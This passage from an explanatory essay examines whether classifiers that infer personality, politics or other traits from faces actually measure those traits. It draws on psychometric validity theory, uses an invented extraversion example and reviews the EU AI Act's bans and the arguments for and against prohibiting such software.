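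A correlation can also be too high. A questionnaire about attitudes to the church should roughly separate churchgoers from other people, but Cronbach and Meehl write that too close a match would suggest the test is partly invalid. By that standard, the perfect AUC of the retinal autism classifier was a warning sign.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Reliability is agreement between very similar methods, such as two portraits scored by the same classifier, while validity is agreement between very different ones, such as a portrait and a friend's description. In one of their examples, from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy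 scores from a word-association test. The 0.74 correlation more likely arose because children who liked a classmate rated that classmate highly on everything than because courteous children tended to be honest.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) combined these kinds of evidence into a single judgment about what a score means and how people may use it. The table adapts Messick's list to an extraversion score based on portraits.

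| Evidence | What researchers would check |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Whether portraits taken weeks apart give the same person similar scores |
| Content | Whether a portrait shows enough of what extraversion consists of, such as talkativeness |
| Process | Whether the score depends on something that extraversion produces |
| Other measures | Whether the score follows friends' ratings of extraversion more closely than their ratings of other traits |
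| Outcomes | Whether high scorers really do seek more company |
| Consequences | Whether anyone is worse off because of something unrelated to extraversion |

A score can go wrong by leaving out part of the trait or by including something else. Scores based on a still portrait leave out how much the person talks, for example. Relying on spurious cues is an example of the second problem, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance.

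Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought these ideas to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argue that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms arise when the quantity a system computes doesn't match the quality it is supposed to represent.

### An invented extraversion score

Suppose a company trains a classifier on portraits of people who completed an extraversion questionnaire, then tests it on 5,000 new people. The numbers are invented.

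| The classifier's score compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Self-reported extraversion | 0.30 |
| Self-reported agreeableness | 0.35 |
| Smiling in the portrait | 0.60 |

The company can truthfully say that its score predicts extraversion, since it correctly identifies the more extraverted of two people about 60% of the time. But it identifies the more agreeable of two people 61% of the time, so the company has slightly better evidence for selling the same product as an agreeableness test.

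This breaks one of Campbell and Fiske's rules. A score should correlate more highly with another measure of the same trait than with a measure of a different trait taken by a different method. They thought the rule might seem too obvious to need stating, but found that published tests often broke it. (The sample size matters here. If the two questionnaire scores correlate at 0.20, the gap between 0.30 and 0.35 is about three standard errors with 5,000 people but only one with 500, when it could easily be luck.)

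Among equally agreeable people, the score would still correlate with extraversion at 0.25, so it carries some information about that trait. But an employer who sees only a high score can't tell whether the applicant is outgoing, kind or just good at smiling for photographs.

If smiling correlates with self-reported extraversion at 0.25, it could account for half of the 0.30 (0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15). Cronbach and Meehl suggest squaring a score's correlation with an irrelevant quality to find the minimum share of the score's variation that is irrelevant. For smiling, that would be 0.60², or 36%. But whether smiling is irrelevant is debatable, since extraversion may itself make people smile more. Messick calls such decisions "tricky and contentious". Even if smiling counts as a sign of extraversion, it is a poor basis for measuring it, because smiling is also a sign of agreeableness, and people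 may smile only because a photographer asked them to.

Campbell and Fiske also expect traits to be related to one another in the same way whichever method is used to measure them. The networks in the Russian personality study failed this check because they reversed the relationship between openness and agreeableness.

### Does the trait cause the score?

Some psychologists think this approach relies too much on correlations. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute affects the score rather than how it relates to other attributes.

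This definition is lenient in one respect. If extraversion makes people smile and the classifier responds to smiles, then extraversion causes some of the differences in scores, and the invented test would seem to pass. *Rethinking psychological measurement validity* deals with this by requiring a causal relationship "of sufficient strength". That is an improvement, but someone still has to decide how strong is sufficient.

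In another respect, the definition is much stricter than usual practice, as the laboratory study of political orientation shows. Kosinski and colleagues proposed three pathways, but a classifier would measure political orientation only through the one from the mind to the face, because only then would political orientation affect the photograph. In the other two cases, the classifier would predict political orientation without measuring it, much as a mother's height predicts her daughter's.

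On the causal view, extraversion would lead to a habit of smiling, the habit would affect the photograph, and the photograph would affect the invented score. Explanation methods such as heat maps and counterfactual images describe only the last step, and nothing in the classifier can show why the person smiled.

Messick suggests that directly studying how people arrive at their test answers may be the most illuminating evidence. A psychologist can ask someone to think aloud while solving a maths problem, or track their eyes. With a portrait, the corresponding process in the person ended when the photo was taken. Explanation methods instead examine what the classifier did with the photo afterwards.

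Explanation methods are still useful, mainly for showing that a score does not mean what its name suggests. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if students get maths questions wrong because they misread them, a low score no longer shows that they are bad at maths. In another of their cases, "empathy" tests scored people on how well they predicted someone else's questionnaire answers. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended partly on how the test-takers saw people in general, so they could not be evidence of sensitivity to a particular person. The Danish heat map provided similar evidence of a problem when it highlighted a shirt collar.

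Researchers would have to study people to support the rest of the chain. For example, they could photograph the same volunteers with and without an instruction to smile, or check whether people smile more in photos taken in years when their friends describe them as more outgoing.

### What the label records

Andrews and colleagues observe that, strictly speaking, a classifier trained on labelled examples predicts the judgment of whoever supplied the labels. Papers often use the same name for labels that record quite different things.

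| Label | What it records | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score | How people describe themselves | Wanting to look good, reading the questions differently |
| Strangers' votes or ratings | The impression someone makes | Stereotypes, fame, clothes |
| Arrest or conviction | What police and courts did | Where police patrol, who can afford a lawyer |
| Dating profile | Which partners a user said they wanted | How safe it is to be open, which options the site offers |
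| Medical diagnosis | What a clinician concluded | Who gets referred, what doctors expect to find |

A model can predict impressions of personality very well without predicting personality itself. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on votes about people's Myers-Briggs types, giving more weight to people with more votes and to people whose voters agreed. The main part of the training ignored a person's label for a trait unless more than 75% of the voters chose the same side. This is a sensible way to learn what most voters think, but voters who share a stereotype also agree with one another, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

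Chen and colleagues imagine a robot that assesses a stranger's face and chooses its opening words accordingly. Choosing well requires information about what the person is like, but the labels record only what other people assumed. A mistake would be easy to correct once the person started talking, so this use is much less worrying than hiring.

Official records can mislead in a similar way. Andrews and colleagues imagine a medical system that learns from doctors' past diagnoses. A woman arrives with nausea, sweating and pain in her jaw and upper back, and the system suggests anxiety. These are typical symptoms of a heart attack in women, but doctors have often missed them because most of the research was on men. On a test set labelled by the same doctors, the system's mistake would count as correct.

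A classifier is not necessarily worse than its labels. Before thermometers, people judged heat by touch. Mercury readings matched their judgments only roughly, but different observers got the same readings, and substances melted at nearly the same reading every time. Physicists eventually explained why mercury expands, too. Cronbach and Meehl call this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps. They add that psychologists first trusted intelligence tests because the results agreed with teachers' judgments, and later trusted the tests over the teachers.

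So a correlation of 0.30 with a questionnaire doesn't prove that a personality score based on portraits is wrong, since in principle the questionnaire could be wrong instead. To show this, researchers would need evidence like that for the thermometer, such as a portrait score that predicts friends' ratings and everyday behaviour better than the questionnaire does. None of the face studies described so far has provided such evidence.

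### Different uses, different evidence

Shepard (2016) argues that researchers should organise validation around particular uses of a test. This helps when validating predictions of personal traits, because the same classifier may be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

A privacy warning needs the least evidence about the trait, as long as the classifier works on the photographs that a government or company would have. An explanation can help by identifying cues that those photographs would lack. An inaccurate classifier is still dangerous, because a police force that trusts it will also harm the people it wrongly flags.

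A scientific claim about faces and traits has to meet nearly all the standards in Messick's list, but the effect can be small. A correlation of 0.10 would be interesting if it held up in controlled photographs, was specific to one trait and came with evidence about its cause. Errors for individuals matter less because the researcher isn't deciding anything about a particular person.

Hiring reverses these priorities. Suppose the invented score correlates with extraversion at 0.30, and extraversion correlates with sales at 0.20. If the score is related to sales only through extraversion, its correlation with sales is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. An employer who used the score to choose between two applicants would pick the better seller about 52% of the time. The score might predict sales better than this for another reason, perhaps because customers like people who smile, but then the employer needs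 evidence that it predicts sales, not personality.

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the main US professional body for workplace psychologists, published recommendations for AI-based selection tests in 2023. It recommended that scores be clearly related to the job, predict performance or another relevant outcome, stay consistent on retesting and be fair. It also recommended that developers document their decisions so that others can audit them. A heat map alone would not satisfy any of these requirements.

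Legal requirements can be weaker. Sharma (2024) reports in *To Be, Or Not To Be?* that a few US states and cities regulate software that predicts applicants' traits, but mostly by requiring notice or a bias audit. An audit that only compares how often applicants from different groups pass does not test validity, because a program that tossed a coin for each applicant would satisfy it.

Fairness also depends on which cues the classifier uses. It might give an applicant with partial facial paralysis a low extraversion score because of the paralysis, which has nothing to do with extraversion. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty and considers it a major source of unfairness in testing. Average accuracy would hardly reveal it, because few applicants have the condition.

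Researchers should test a diagnostic classifier on patients like those it will be used on, including people whose diagnosis is still uncertain. Comparing obvious cases with healthy volunteers makes the task too easy. Specialists should make the reference diagnosis without seeing the classifier's score, and researchers should check whether patients do better when doctors have that score. A classifier could meet all these standards before anyone understood how it worked, although an explanation might later reveal that it depended on one hospital's scanner.

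### Should harm count against validity?

Messick includes the social consequences of testing in validity. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, object that this mixes up three questions: whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, whether there is good evidence that it does, and whether anyone should use it. They argue that a test's use can be unjust however well it measures, and that using it for a good cause doesn't make it measure any better.

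The dispute is smaller than it sounds, because Messick says only that bad consequences should not result from flaws in the measurement. If a test is accurate and people still suffer from its use, Messick calls that a problem of social policy, not of validity.

For personal traits, it seems safer to consider whether a test is valid separately from whether it should be sold. Validation can show that a product doesn't work, but not that a working product should be on sale. In a country that punishes homosexuality, for example, a more valid test of sexual orientation would be more dangerous, because the police could use it to find more gay people.

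### What European law prohibits

The European Union bans some of these predictions, however accurate they are. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, Article 5(1)(g) of the Act prohibits selling or using systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data, such as facial measurements, to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban has applied since February 2025.

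The ban does not cover labelling or filtering a lawfully acquired set of images, which developers might do to check that a collection is balanced, and it allows police to sort biometric data in some cases. The Act as a whole exempts systems built solely for scientific research. A European university could therefore repeat the laboratory study of politics without breaking the AI Act, though data-protection law would still apply. But a company could not sell the resulting classifier for use on voters.

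Personality, gender and medical diagnoses are also missing from the list. In 2021, when the Act was still a draft, two European data-protection bodies asked for a ban that included categorisation by gender (Stark and Hutson, 2022, *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*). Other provisions of the Act fill some gaps. One prohibits using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, and another prohibits most emotion recognition at work and in schools.

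Software that screens job applicants is normally "high-risk", so it is legal but subject to duties such as risk assessment. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but Biometric Update's *EU publishes Digital Omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain* reports that the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

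The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 and left the ban on biometric categorisation in place. It added two prohibitions to the same article, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Both apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*). A company that scores applicants' conscientiousness from portraits is therefore outside the ban as long as it doesn't infer a listed trait or an emotion, although this kind of score is the hardest to validate.

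### The case for banning more

Stark and Hutson want to abolish what they call physiognomic AI, meaning software that infers or ranks people's character, abilities, protected status or future prospects from their bodies or behaviour. They consider the practice unjust in itself, even with better data. They also reject safeguards such as consent and human review, and compare human review to assigning a supervisor to each phrenologist in a world where phrenologists with calipers worked in every office.

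Their most practical argument is that without a general ban, the burden of proof falls on regulators, who have to challenge products one by one and dispute the evidence for each. They want US lawmakers to declare the whole practice unfair and deceptive. Some American cities set a precedent by outlawing phrenology for money, along with fortune-telling. The argument is persuasive because validating even one classifier can require new photographs, new volunteers and months of work, and the vendor can release a new version in the meantime.

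The factual part of their case is weaker than the moral part. They write that such systems predict no better than random number generators and that reliable judgments of character from appearance are impossible. The first claim is wrong for several classifiers, including those in the laboratory study of politics and the two replications of the dating-site study, though the second may be right for individuals. A vendor can attack a ban based on the claim that nothing works by citing any result slightly better than guessing, but such a result doesn't weaken the moral argument.

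Sharma uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems meant to do tasks that no AI could ever perform, such as predicting criminality or sexuality. Criminality, on this view, is not a human trait at all. That is a strong objection, and it fits Borsboom and colleagues' first condition, since nothing can measure an attribute that doesn't exist. Sexuality is real, but Sharma considers it impossible to map a subjective social identity onto physical features. The claim that this is impossible by definition is less convincing, because people's identities affect how they dress, groom and pose. A photograph can therefore carry some information about identity, and how much is an empirical question. Sharma accepts that the examples are contentious and takes them from other writers without defending each one.

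Sharma also warns against "criti-hype", criticism that repeats exaggerated claims about a technology to raise alarm. A privacy warning can easily become criti-hype, because telling people that a computer can detect who is gay may both frighten them and advertise the product.

### The case for studying weak predictions

Other critics of emotion recognition favor narrower bans. According to Sharma, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, recommended a ban for federal law enforcement but not for everyone, because some uses might be valuable and deserved research. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wanted to keep the technology out of high-stakes decisions but let research continue.

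There are good reasons to let such research continue. Companies and governments can train these classifiers in private, and the public can't judge the threat if nobody else is allowed to test them. Research can also discredit beliefs about faces: a ban would have prevented Kosinski's large study of facial width, for example, and left the small studies linking wide faces to aggression unchallenged.

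A weak correlation can be worth knowing about even if it is useless for judging individuals. If the correlation of 0.22 between faces and politics holds up in tests with three-dimensional scans, it might reveal something about how people respond to one another's looks, but it would still give an employer or a police officer no good reason to guess a stranger's politics.

The research raises problems of consent and misuse, though. The children in the retracted autism dataset never agreed to take part, and people with worse intentions than the researchers can use a published method. Andrews and colleagues report that companies have already turned similar methods into products, including one marketed to defence contractors that supposedly detects terrorists, paedophiles and bingo players. Researchers can reduce these problems by getting consent, stating in advance what a result would and wouldn't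 support, and withholding a trained classifier when outsiders can check the result without it. A law that exempts research also has to exclude pilot projects on real job applicants from the exemption.
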